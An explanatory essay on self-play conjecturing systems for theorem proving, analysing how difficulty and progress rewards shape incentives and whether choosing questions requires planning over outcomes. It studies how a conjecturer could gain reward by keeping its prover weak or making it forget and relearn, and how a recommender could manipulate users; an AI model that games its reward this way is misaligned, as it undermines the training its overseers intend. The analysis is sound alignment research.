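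Training can also favour conjecturers that make the solver worse. R-Zero is meant to improve its solver, and it rewards questions that leave the solver uncertain. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) took 200 questions from each of five rounds and had another language model check whether they were valid. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth, and was under 28% among the fifth-round questions that R-Zero kept for training. The study also trained a model on 1,273 of R-Zero's questions, and trained it again after repairing the 507 invalid ones. The comparison indicated that invalid questions contribute to the solver's decline.

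### Why a difficulty reward is myopic

In round *t*, a system with a difficulty reward trains its conjecturer to maximise

E[*g*(succ(*c*, *f*ₜ))],

which is the average reward over the conjectures *c* that it generates. As before, *f*ₜ is the current prover, succ is its success rate and *g* is the reward rule. Earlier rounds have already determined *f*ₜ, so a change in the conjecturer changes *c* but leaves *f*ₜ as it is. The conjectures do affect the next prover:

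*f*ₜ₊₁ = Train(*f*ₜ, accepted proofs from round *t*).

But *f*ₜ₊₁ does not appear in the average. In the next round, the system scores new conjectures against *f*ₜ₊₁ and again treats the prover as fixed. No conjecture gets credit for its effect on a later round, so the objective is myopic.

Suppose one conjecture has a pass rate of 10% and its proof contains nothing reusable. Another has a pass rate of 20%, and its proof would prepare the prover for a hundred theorems in the next round. GAR would give the first a reward of 0.9 and the second a reward of 0.8, regardless of how many later theorems the second proof would prepare the prover for.

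*D²Evo* (2026) trains a model to write reasoning problems. It scores each problem with a frozen copy of the solver from the previous round and gives the full reward if the copy's accuracy falls within a target band.

Absolute Zero is a less obvious case because the same model proposes and solves the tasks. Its reward for proposing a task is 1 minus the success rate, so it could in principle raise that reward by solving tasks badly. But training treats this reward as a fixed number and uses it to reinforce only the proposal. It reinforces correct solutions separately, so a failed attempt gets no credit for making the task look hard.

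### Rewards measured after training

SOAR's reward includes later ability, but only the student's gain over ten training steps. The teacher gets no reward for questions that don't improve the student within those steps, even if they would let it learn twice as much from the next set. Promoting a trained copy of the student means that later questions train a stronger student, but it adds nothing to the reward for earlier questions. Sundaram and colleagues observed at most four promotions in a run.

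*INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a system might adopt such a short horizon. A generator reads textbook passages and writes questions with answers, and a solver trains on them. Ideally, the solver would train on these questions until it stopped improving, and the generator's score would be the solver's final accuracy on the problems people care about. But that would require a complete training run for every change to the generator. It would also judge a curriculum only by its end point, although a solver needs different questions at different stages. The paper therefore uses a "myopic one-step objective" instead, the solver's accuracy after a single update.

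INFUSER estimates the effect of that update much as *CompassPlay* does, using 800 science questions as its reference. It raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average score on four tests of general reasoning from 34.4% to 40.6%, compared with 37.6% for Absolute Zero's method and 37.1% for R-Zero's. INFUSER had textbooks and the other two methods did not, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. SPICE, which also draws on documents but uses a difficulty reward, reported 38.8% in its own tests.

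Researchers who train AI tutors also measure later improvement. *Sherpa* (2026) trains a teacher on how much a simulated student improves over a dialogue of several turns. In *The Assistance Dilemma*, the student is a language model with frozen weights, so any improvement must come from the text of the conversation and would disappear without it. A reward for "later ability" can therefore measure an improvement that lasts only a few minutes.

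### Adding up progress over rounds

A reward for progress amounts to valuing future capability if the conjecturer also gets credit for later rounds. Let *J*(*t*) be the percentage of a fixed set of test theorems that the prover can prove at the start of round *t*. The signed progress in that round is *J*(*t* + 1) − *J*(*t*). Over *T* rounds, the rewards add up to

[*J*(1) − *J*(0)] + [*J*(2) − *J*(1)] + … + [*J*(*T*) − *J*(*T* − 1)] = *J*(*T*) − *J*(0).

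The values between the first and the last each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The conjecturer cannot change *J*(0), the prover's ability before the first round. To maximise the sum, it therefore has to maximise *J*(*T*), the prover's final ability.

The table compares two plans for a prover that starts at 10%. One drills the prover on calculations it can nearly do, and the other introduces induction, which helps little at first.

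| Plan | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 | Total progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drill | 10% | 16% | 18% | 19% | 9 points |
| Induction | 10% | 11% | 20% | 35% | 25 points |

A myopic conjecturer that receives a progress reward would choose the drill in round 1, because the drill earns 6 points immediately and induction earns only 1. A far-sighted conjecturer would choose induction. Both have the same reward formula in each round, so their choices differ only because training assigns credit differently.

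Gains and losses cancel only if progress is signed. If the prover's ability goes from 10% to 20%, back to 10% and up to 20% again, signed progress adds up to 10 points, the net gain, while absolute progress adds up to 30. A conjecturer trained to maximise total absolute progress over time could therefore get more reward by making the prover forget and relearn the same thing. Counting only gains has the same problem, since they add up to 20 points. MAGELLAN uses absolute progress but avoids this incentive because it does not train its goal selector to maximise a total over time.

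The tests also have to stay the same across rounds. Suppose the system tests only inequalities in round 1, and the prover gains 10 points. In round 2 the system tests only number theory, and the prover gains another 10 points but forgets what it learned about inequalities. The rewards add up to 20 points although the first gain has disappeared. The Lean version of *CompassPlay* has this weakness because it measures each conjecture against the proof of a different seed theorem. SOAR draws a new random sample of 64 hard problems at each step, but from the same pool, so it measures the same ability with some noise.

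SOAR still does not meet all the conditions, because it discards most of the students it trains. If three sets of questions each raised accuracy by 2 points and the system discarded the improved student each time, the teacher's rewards would total 6 points, but the student the system kept would not have improved.

Many reinforcement learning methods count later rewards for less by multiplying each one by a discount factor *γ* between 0 and 1 for every round of delay. The values in the middle then no longer cancel, and the total becomes

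*γ*^(*T* − 1) *J*(*T*) − *J*(0) + (1 − *γ*)[*J*(1) + *γJ*(2) + … + *γ*^(*T* − 2) *J*(*T* − 1)].

The conjecturer is now rewarded for ability along the way as well as at the end. In the example with two plans, induction gives the higher total only if *γ* is above about 0.40. Discounting also gives some reward for a temporary gain. With *γ* = 0.9, a gain of 10 points that disappears in the next round adds 10 − 9 = 1 to the total, while a gain that lasts adds 10, so the conjecturer still does better by making improvements last. When *γ* is 0, only the first round counts and the learner is myopic again.

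### Foresight with a difficulty reward

If a conjecturer's reward measures difficulty, giving it credit for later rounds can reward it more when the prover doesn't learn. Suppose it receives 1 minus the pass rate in each of three rounds and has only one kind of hard statement to offer. If the prover learns nothing, the pass rate stays at 0.2 and the rewards total 0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 2.4. If the prover learns, the pass rates might be 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9, and the rewards total only 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.3.

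The example of the 60-digit numbers showed that a difficulty reward can keep rewarding useless practice. Training the conjecturer to maximize reward over later rounds as well as the current one would make this problem worse. In the first round, a useful conjecture and a useless one with the same pass rate both earn 0.8, so the immediate reward doesn't favor either. But the useless one leads to higher rewards later, because it keeps the prover weak.

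This argument assumes that new hard conjectures are scarce. If the conjecturer can always find new statements that the improved prover proves 20% of the time, it earns 2.4 whether or not the prover learns. GAR's results suggest this is possible for a while, since its trained prover succeeded in about 20 to 24% of attempts on each batch after the first, even though the batches became harder. Hard conjectures are more likely to become scarce in a small domain, in a very long run, or with a conjecturer that does not learn, as when Bailey and colleagues froze SGS's conjecturer for a comparison.

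At first, the conjecturer can even have an incentive to improve the prover, because it receives no reward when the prover fails on everything. If training raised the pass rates from 0 to 0.2 and then kept them there, the three rewards would be 0, 0.8 and 0.8. A far-sighted conjecturer with a difficulty reward would therefore benefit from a prover just good enough to prove hard statements occasionally. It would gain nothing from improving the prover further unless the prover could then prove new hard statements.

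### Which effects a reward gives a reason to control

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed a general way to analyse questions like this. They draw a decision, the things it affects and the reward as points in a diagram, with arrows from causes to effects. They prove that a system can have an incentive to control something as a means to reward only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the reward.

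Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts and earns reward when users click. The posts can change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the program may have an incentive to manipulate opinions. The designers can remove this incentive by rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the users' original preferences. The posts may still change users' opinions, but the program no longer gains from it. Everitt and colleagues count such a change as a side effect, even if every optimal program would cause it.

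When a conjecture is scored against the current prover, it can affect the next prover, but the next prover doesn't affect this round's reward. Any improvement in the prover is therefore a side effect, just as a change in the user is a side effect when a post is scored against the original user. If rewards are added up over several rounds, a conjecture can affect the total by changing the next prover, which changes the next pass rates and rewards. Using the same frozen prover for every round would remove this effect.

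| The conjecturer maximises | Can it gain by changing the later prover? | Which change helps it |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty in this round | no | none |
| Signed progress in this round | yes, for the next prover | improvement |
| Difficulty over all rounds | yes | often stagnation, if hard conjectures are scarce |
| Signed progress over all rounds | yes | improvement by the end |
| Absolute progress over all rounds | yes | improvement and forgetting in turn |

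The last column comes from the arithmetic above. The diagrams show only whether an incentive is possible, not its strength or direction.

### Incentives that training keeps hidden

A system may also have an incentive that its training never leads it to act on. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can raise their future performance by changing the data they will receive. They call an incentive present if a behaviour would improve performance, revealed if the learner would adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually adopts it. Rewarding difficulty over many rounds can create an incentive to keep the prover weak, but this incentive stays hidden when training covers only one round.

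One of their tests puts a program in a prisoner's dilemma against its past self. Defecting gains half a point now but loses one point in the next round, so always defecting averages −0.5 points per round, compared with 0 for always cooperating. A learner should cooperate if its discount factor is above one half, and defect if it values only the current round. A standard method that rewarded only the current round did learn to defect.

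Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel, periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and slightly changes their settings. Many of the learners now cooperated, although each still trained only on its current reward. The outer process had copied the learners that did well over time. In a simulated news service, the same addition improved predictions but also changed users' interests faster and by more.

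STP, GAR and SGS, as described, include no outer process of this kind, but a research team could easily add one by training many conjecturers and keeping those with the highest rewards. If the reward measured difficulty, that process could favour conjecturers whose provers had stopped learning. Keeping the conjecturers with the strongest provers would instead favour long-term improvement. Researchers already do something similar by hand when they compare designs and publish the one that produces the best prover.

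Krueger and colleagues also found that long-term behaviour can appear by accident. A learner that cooperates now has usually cooperated in the previous round too, so it may attribute the benefits of the earlier action to the present one. In three of five runs, a myopic learner of another type kept cooperating for this reason. GAR and SGS are less prone to this mistake because they compare each conjecture with others in the same batch. All conjectures in a batch face the same prover, so any benefit from earlier rounds is shared between them and mostly cancels out.

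### From reward to goal

Even a far-sighted reward for signed progress would not show whether the conjecturer chooses problems in order to improve later ability. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, its purpose, from what it optimises for, its goal. A bottle cap's purpose is to keep water in a bottle, but only its designer searched for a shape that would do so. On the paper's definition, a system optimises for something only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective it represents.

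Training can also produce a different goal from the one in the reward. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or to look for red things, and nobody can tell which until it enters a maze with blue doors. Similarly, a conjecturer could learn to write hard statements or instructive ones while the two usually coincide. The statements about 60-digit numbers separate these goals, since they are hard but teach nothing.

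Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* concerns a common family of methods that make actions more likely after they earn reward, without learning a model of what the actions will cause. Suppose a person rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. Training strengthens whatever led to that result, such as recognising rubbish and moving toward it. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if those thoughts helped produce the action. Turner also points out that selecting for a result does not generally produce something that aims at it. For example, evolution selected organisms for spreading their genes, but people do not mainly pursue that.

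So training a conjecturer on *J*(*T*) − *J*(0) could teach it only good habits, such as writing an easier induction problem whenever the seed contains a hard one. Such a habit could greatly raise the prover's final ability without the conjecturer predicting what the prover will learn. SOAR's teacher learned to write useful questions without seeing the hard problems, which shows that a system can learn to teach well with little information about the goal.

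The argument is weaker for conjecturers that start as language models. Such a model has been trained on a great deal of text about teaching and learning, so it may already have ideas about what a student will gain that further training can strengthen. Turner acknowledges that pretraining changes the starting point in a way the essay does not analyse. The essay shows that a reward for later ability need not produce a conjecturer that cares about that ability, but it does not rule out such a conjecturer.

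### The case for an as-if reading

Someone might answer that hidden mechanisms don't matter. People attribute goals to dogs, companies and chess programs because it helps predict what they will do, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. By that standard, a conjecturer aims to improve the prover if it behaves as though it does.

There are good reasons to say that a curriculum reward values future capability. When the prover masters one kind of statement, the conjecturer moves on to harder ones, as a teacher would. An observer who assumed that GAR's conjecturer was trying to keep its prover learning would have correctly predicted harder problems in later batches. The link between difficulty and learning is also more than a coincidence, because by Foster and colleagues' argument, avoiding pass rates of 0 and 1 is necessary for improvement under most training methods.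 And we say that a good human teacher wants the class to learn without requiring evidence that the teacher has forecast the class's progress.

But the same behaviour fits the simpler goal of writing statements that the prover rarely proves. The two goals predict different behaviour when the hardest questions aren't the most useful for learning, and the evidence from those cases favours the simpler goal. If R-Zero's question writer were optimising for the solver's improvement, its share of invalid questions would have fallen, but it rose.

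Experiments with solvers that cannot learn support the same conclusion. *Ask-E* (2026) trains a model to write questions for two solvers with frozen weights. A question earns 1 point if exactly one solver answers it correctly, 0.2 if both do and −0.2 if neither does. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses a predictor of success rates, trained once on a frozen model, to reward a task writer. The share of coding tasks of suitable difficulty roughly doubled. This search for suitable difficulty looks just like a teacher's, although no solver was improving. Training only to ask questions did improve the *Ask-E* model's own mathematics, which the reward did not measure.

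Hubinger and colleagues add that almost anything can be described as if it had a goal. A bottle cap, for example, acts as if its goal were to behave like a bottle cap. Such a description is informative only if it helps predict what a system would do in new circumstances. For self-play conjecturing systems, assuming that the system seeks problems with low but positive pass rates has predicted more than assuming that it seeks a better prover.

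### Changing what the conjecturer expects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) turns this idea into an experimental test. It defines agents roughly as systems that would change their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse can go left or right to look for cheese, which is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, so choosing right gives it a 70% chance of getting the cheese, and choosing left a 30% chance. If the cheese were usually on the left and the mouse knew it, the mouse would choose left. A rock blocking a pipe doesn't fit the definition, because it would not move if the pipe became wider.

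Kenton and colleagues' definition of an agent can apply to the process that made a system without applying to the system itself. A thermostat does not adapt if someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. Similarly, they count reinforcement learning as an agent, but usually not a trained program with frozen weights. If a conjecturer writes different statements after several rounds of retraining, this may show only that the training process adapts.

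To test the conjecturer itself, researchers could freeze its weights and give it the same seeds with two different prompts. One would state that the prover will train on the proofs of the conjecturer's statements. The other would state that nobody will train the prover and that the system will delete the proofs. Both prompts would describe the same difficulty reward. Researchers could then offer the conjecturer two kinds of statement with equal pass rates, such as the 60-digit guessing statements and the induction statements.

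A conjecturer that selects problems to improve the prover's later ability should choose induction more often when the prover will learn than when it will not. A conjecturer that only follows habits about difficulty should choose the same mixture in both conditions. If a conjecturer chose induction in 70% of 400 choices when the prover would learn and 50% of 400 when it would not, the gap would be about six times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance.

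A change in choices could still have a shallow explanation. The word "train" might prompt a language model to write textbook exercises. Researchers could check this by keeping the word but varying the subject they say the prover will face later, such as group theory or inequalities. A conjecturer that chooses problems to prepare the prover should switch subjects to match.

Kenton and colleagues also describe how to test whether an agent values something for itself or as a means. The mouse would stop caring where it slipped if its position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, so it wanted the position only for the cheese. Researchers could test the conjecturer the same way, by telling it that the prover will learn but that the prover's ability will not affect any later reward. If the preference for induction disappeared, the conjecturer had valued the prover's ability only as a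 way to earn reward.

A null result would be hard to interpret for some of these systems. Minimo's network accepts only its own formal language as input, so researchers cannot tell it about the prover's future. SGS's conjecturer starts from a model that Bailey and colleagues describe as poor at following instructions, and it initially produced a usable conjecture only 51.5% of the time. If a sentence about the prover's training had no effect, the model might have failed to understand it. Researchers would first need to confirm that the model can answer simple questions about the two conditions.

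*Ask-E* and *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* cover the half of this comparison in which the solver never learns. The other half would use the same question writer with a solver that does learn, and would vary the information the question writer receives.

In a related experiment, *Do Large Language Models Mentalize When They Teach?* (2026) tests language models as teachers. A learner moves through a network of points with different values, knowing only some of the connections. The teacher sees the learner's route and reveals one connection to help the learner score more. In one case, the learner moves from point 5 to point 9, worth 1, although points 7 and 8, worth 2 each, are also within reach. A teacher that reasons about the learner can infer that the learner doesn't know the connections to 7 and 8. The experiment tests whether the teacher's choice depends on what the learner knows now.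 A version for conjecturers would also have to vary what the prover could learn next.

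## Whether choosing targets shows planning over outcomes

No experiment has yet shown that a conjecturing system chooses a statement because of what proving it will lead to. Some AI safety researchers argue that highly capable thinking of any kind requires planning toward outcomes. A system that became very good at choosing mathematical questions without such planning would be evidence against their view.

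### The claim that capable thinking requires planning

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of advanced AI, defines planning over outcomes in Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*. A system that plans this way must predict where each option leads and rank the results. One method is backward chaining, which starts from the desired outcome and works back through the steps that would lead to it until it reaches something the system can do now.

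A system can plan over outcomes while predicting them only within a narrow domain. Arbital counts a chess program that searches many moves ahead as planning over outcomes, because it picks moves for their effect on later positions. People can also plan across domains. For example, someone might choose a chess move to win a game, and with it a tournament, then use the prize money to rent a car and fetch milk from the supermarket.

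Yudkowsky gives two reasons to suspect that advanced AI will need planning over outcomes, though he presents them as worries rather than proofs. First, strong optimisation for almost any result may eventually produce planners, as natural selection produced humans without forecasting anything. Second, an advanced system may have to choose what to think about based on what the thinking is likely to yield. This second reason applies directly to conjecturing, since a conjecture gives the prover something to think about.

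Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, argues that a system that succeeds at long projects must keep returning to its target, because plans keep running into obstacles in a large and surprising world. Soares calls this wanting "in the behaviorist sense", which implies nothing about feelings or inner workings. People might say that a blender wanted to blend apples if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry and filled itself with apples, but nobody would say this of an ordinary blender. On this view, an AI's weakness at long projects and its lack of goal-like behaviour are nearly the same fact.

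Soares admits the point seems almost tautological. If wanting something just means returning to it despite obstacles, then success at long projects with obstacles implies wanting by definition. Showing that such a system would also resist shutdown, for example, takes a further argument.

In a 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, the AI researcher Richard Ngo imagined training an AI to prove theorems, with one part setting problems and another solving them, much as in GAR. He expected that it could far surpass people without having goals about the world. Yudkowsky replied that proving theorems and acting in the world have more in common than they seem to, and compared them to driving red cars and driving blue ones, where a system that learns the first can almost do the second. People already pursue goals when they prove small theorems on the way to larger ones.

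But Yudkowsky also thought it plausible that someone could build a superhuman prover that was not an agent, perhaps guided by a search procedure like AlphaZero's. So his position does not imply that a program must make plans about the world to prove a theorem it has been given. Empirical science seemed to him harder to separate from planning, because designing an experiment means searching for a set-up whose effects will distinguish between hypotheses.

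### The claim that reasoning can do without agency

In *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Ngo (2021) starts from the observation that AI systems have met several "grand challenges", such as chess, with far less generality than people expected them to need.

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, goes further and describes advanced AI as a collection of services that perform tasks. One of these services is developing new ones, guided by human goals. It treats agents as one kind of product, "rather than a natural or necessary engine of progress". STP fits this description well, since its roles perform separate tasks and researchers decide what the whole system is for. Four years later, in *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that the report's model fitted reality quite well, although language models had developed very differently from what the report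 had anticipated.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world instead of acting on it. It would assign probabilities to competing theories and use them to answer questions. It would keep no memory between questions and would be trained on a fixed dataset. If training instead rewarded long-term accuracy, the system might earn more reward by making the world more predictable.

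A system that helps with research still has to choose questions. Scientist AI would pick experiments by expected information gain, which is the amount by which the result should reduce uncertainty about the theories. People would then carry out the experiments. Suppose four theories are equally likely. If two of them predict that an experiment will succeed and two that it will fail, either result rules out two theories, a gain of 1 bit. If only one theory predicts success, the expected gain is

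1/4 × 2 + 3/4 × log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.81 bits,

because the likelier result rules out only one theory. The system would favour the first experiment.

This rule predicts the results of each option and ranks them, so it meets Arbital's definition over a narrow domain. Yudkowsky also singled out this part of science as planning. Bengio and colleagues recognise some of the danger. They would rule out experiments that tamper with the source of the information, and they acknowledge that asking the system for action plans could bring back the risks of agency. The two sides therefore agree more than they seem to about how research questions get chosen, but they disagree about whether such choices can stay within a narrow domain and whether the system making them would develop lasting goals of its own.

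Scientist AI is a research plan, so its performance cannot yet settle the dispute. Self-play conjecturing systems already exist, and they have to choose questions too.

### Why choosing the question matters

A prover that is given a theorem does not have to decide whether the theorem is worth proving. It succeeds if the proof assistant accepts its proof of the statement, whether or not anyone ever uses the theorem. Poesia and colleagues say that a key skill of human mathematicians is deciding which conjectures are worth considering, and they point out that the usual benchmarks don't test this skill because people supply all the problems.

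Choosing a question seems to require more foresight because much of a question's value lies in what its answer makes possible. *LLM Framework for Discovering Major Mathematical Conjectures* (Wong, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) argues that problems like the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed, are important partly because they connect separate areas of mathematics and direct years of research, not just because they are difficult. A mathematician choosing which statement to work on has to judge its importance before anyone has proved it.

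A prover that is given a theorem may still choose intermediate targets, however. To prove that 30 divides *n*⁵ − *n*, it may decide to prove first that 5 divides it. Choosing such a target can involve planning, but only about proofs.

### Planning over proofs and planning over events

Whether a lemma helps prove a theorem is a mathematical fact that doesn't change over time, while what people or machines do with the lemma is an event in the world that depends on who has it and when. The table sorts four choices by what a planner would have to predict.

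| Choice | What a planner would predict | Planning over |
|---|---|---|
| The next step of a proof | Which steps could complete the proof | Proofs |
| A lemma for a target problem | Whether the lemma makes the target easier to prove | Proofs |
| A conjecture for the prover to practise on | What the prover will be able to do after training | Events, in a narrow domain |
| A problem for a research group | What people will discover and how others will use it | Events |

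A conjecture in a self-play system can be useful as a lemma, as a practice problem, or as both. A lemma that the prover already proves every time may still be essential to the target's proof, but practising on it teaches the prover almost nothing. To choose good practice problems by forecasting, a conjecturer would have to predict the effect of a training run, which is an event on a particular computer.

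SGS's judge estimates whether a conjecture would help with a target, so it makes predictions about proofs. SOAR measures the effect of training, but nobody has shown that its teacher predicts that effect. The evidence is therefore mainly about planning over proofs. It provides very little information about planning over events, even within the training process, and none about plans that involve people or money.

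Skill at one kind of planning might carry over to the other. A commenter on Soares's essay uses chess to argue that it need not. A chess program plans many moves ahead but does nothing to stop its opponent from flipping over the board, because it has no representation of a game taking place in the world. Yudkowsky's comparison with red and blue cars suggests that the skill carries over more easily. In the 2021 debate, he argued that a planner built only for hypothetical problems could become dangerous if someone gave it a real one, with no other change.

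Minimo is more like the chess program, since its formal language has no words for people or computers. A conjecturer built on a general language model is probably less confined to mathematics, because its training text also describes the world.

### Choosing without a forecast

The simplest interpretation is that these systems choose targets without planning. Minimo and STP reinforce the kinds of statement that met their criteria before, and this myopic training can produce a habit of writing such statements without forecasting outcomes.

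Arbital calls such systems pseudoconsequentialist, which means they behave in some ways as if they chose actions for their future results, but make no forecasts. A program that learns the video game Pong may simply repeat movements that won earlier games, which works as long as the game stays the same. A change in circumstances can reveal the lack of forecasting. For example, natural selection shaped human desires before birth control existed, and could not adjust them in advance for its use.

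In a similar case, the prover in SGS outgrew the statements of a frozen conjecturer. The full system did adapt, which suggests that the adaptation came from repeated training rather than from the conjecturer's foresight. But the frozen conjecturer's prompt contained a target and no information about the prover's progress, so a conjecturer that could plan might also have failed to adapt.

Defenders of the planning claim can reply that these systems are too weak to count against it. The claim is about highly capable thinking, and natural selection also worked for a very long time before it produced an animal that plans. A conjecturer might begin to forecast with a larger model, longer training and a reward that depends on later results. So far, the rewards have done little to encourage forecasting. Without its judge, SGS's conjecturer could earn reward by joining claims with "or", which requires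 no forecast of what the prover will learn.

They can also reply that Soares's definition does not require a forecast. In each of about 200 rounds, SGS wrote a new conjecture for each target it had not yet proved, however many earlier attempts had failed. In the behaviourist sense, the system as a whole wanted its targets proved. But the researchers programmed the loop that produces this persistence, and they could redirect it by replacing the list of targets.

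In the comments on Soares's essay, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that a system may be equally good at finding the action that would produce the most *X* and the one that would produce the most *Y*, without having either as a goal. Whoever writes the prompt then controls what it pursues. Another commenter replies that such a model, combined with a program that keeps prompting it, could still behave like something with a goal. Both descriptions seem right for SGS, because the conjecturer writes for whichever target it receives and the surrounding program keeps sending it unsolved ones.

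### Choosing badly without human direction

A more sceptical interpretation is that we can learn little about research-level choice from these systems, because they choose badly without human direction. SGS lost its whole advantage when its conjecturer was not given the targets, and the conjectures in Minimo and early versions of STP tended to become padded or repetitive.

Wong and colleagues report that more capable language models also do not reliably produce important conjectures when asked for one directly. The models tend to rephrase famous problems, extend existing theories in obvious ways, or make grand claims that are too vague to check. The researchers' own system therefore starts from a description of a promising area, including patterns that mathematicians have observed and weaker results they have proved. It then scores each candidate conjecture on how fundamental, novel and significant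 it is.

All 20 candidates in their experiment passed checks like those in *LeanConjecturer*, which test that a statement is valid and novel and that aesop cannot prove it. Passing does not show that a candidate matters, since a well-formed false statement would pass too.

The standard behind the sceptical interpretation may be too high for a conjecturer working alone, since human mathematicians get direction from supervisors, colleagues and lists of open problems. The version of SGS without targets also lacked the information it needed to choose well. An expert asked for a meaningful theorem from a random area would probably do little to help a colleague with 3,323 problems that the expert had never seen. The experiment does not show how well a conjecturer could choose among goals it knew about.

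Bad choices do not count against the planning claim either. Soares would expect a system without planning to choose research-level targets badly. Someone who thinks planning is unnecessary could attribute the same failure to a lack of mathematical knowledge or experience. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to find a system that chooses well and then determine whether its choices depend on forecasts.

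### Repairs based on expected use

The changes researchers made to fix these systems give the planning claim some support. STP gives more weight to conjectures that resemble unproved statements, SGS ties each conjecture to a target, and SOAR measures whether practice helped with hard problems. In each case, researchers improved on using difficulty alone by making the choice depend more on what a statement might be useful for.

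SGS's prompt resembles one step of backward chaining, since it works back from a target to a simpler statement. Bailey and colleagues' core hypothesis is that language models can assess whether a subproblem helps achieve a goal.

The pattern supports the claim that a process can reliably choose useful questions only if some part of it estimates or measures what the answers are good for. That part could be a model, a test after training, or a researcher who selects the targets. It does not need lasting goals, and its estimates can be entirely about mathematics. This claim is weaker than Yudkowsky's or Soares's, and Drexler could accept it, since a service can estimate how useful an answer is for someone else's purpose.

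Even this weaker claim depends partly on how researchers measure success. Bailey and colleagues counted how many chosen targets their system proved, which gave an advantage to a conjecturer that could see those targets. A measure that rewarded unexpected discoveries might favour freer exploration. Greek geometers studied the ellipse about 1,800 years before Kepler used it to describe the orbits of planets. They could not have predicted this use, but they may have expected the ellipse to help with other problems in geometry, which would be planning over proofs.

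The repairs may also work because the conjectures resemble the target, rather than because the conjecturer estimates how useful they will be. A conjecturer could learn to write simpler statements that look like the target, and many of these would happen to help. AlphaProof selects variants partly by this kind of textual similarity. In SGS, showing the conjecturer the target helped much more than adding the judge, and imitation could explain much of that benefit.

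Researchers could test this with pairs of statements in which resemblance and usefulness point in opposite directions. Suppose the target is again that 30 divides *n*⁵ − *n*. One candidate says that 30 divides *n*⁵ − *n* whenever *n* is a multiple of 30. It looks almost identical to the target but is trivial and no help with other values of *n*. The other says that 30 divides the product of any five consecutive whole numbers. It looks quite different, but

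*n*⁵ − *n* = (*n* − 2)(*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2) + 5(*n* − 1)*n*(*n* + 1).

The second candidate shows that 30 divides the first term on the right. The other term is 5 times a product of three consecutive numbers, and such a product is always divisible by 6, so 30 divides that term too. A judge that relied on resemblance would prefer the first candidate, while one that could work out how the proof might go would prefer the second. If a judge consistently picked the useful lemma across many unfamiliar pairs, that would be good evidence that it was estimating the lemma's use in a proof. This result would not show that the judge could predict what a prover would learn from practising on the lemma.
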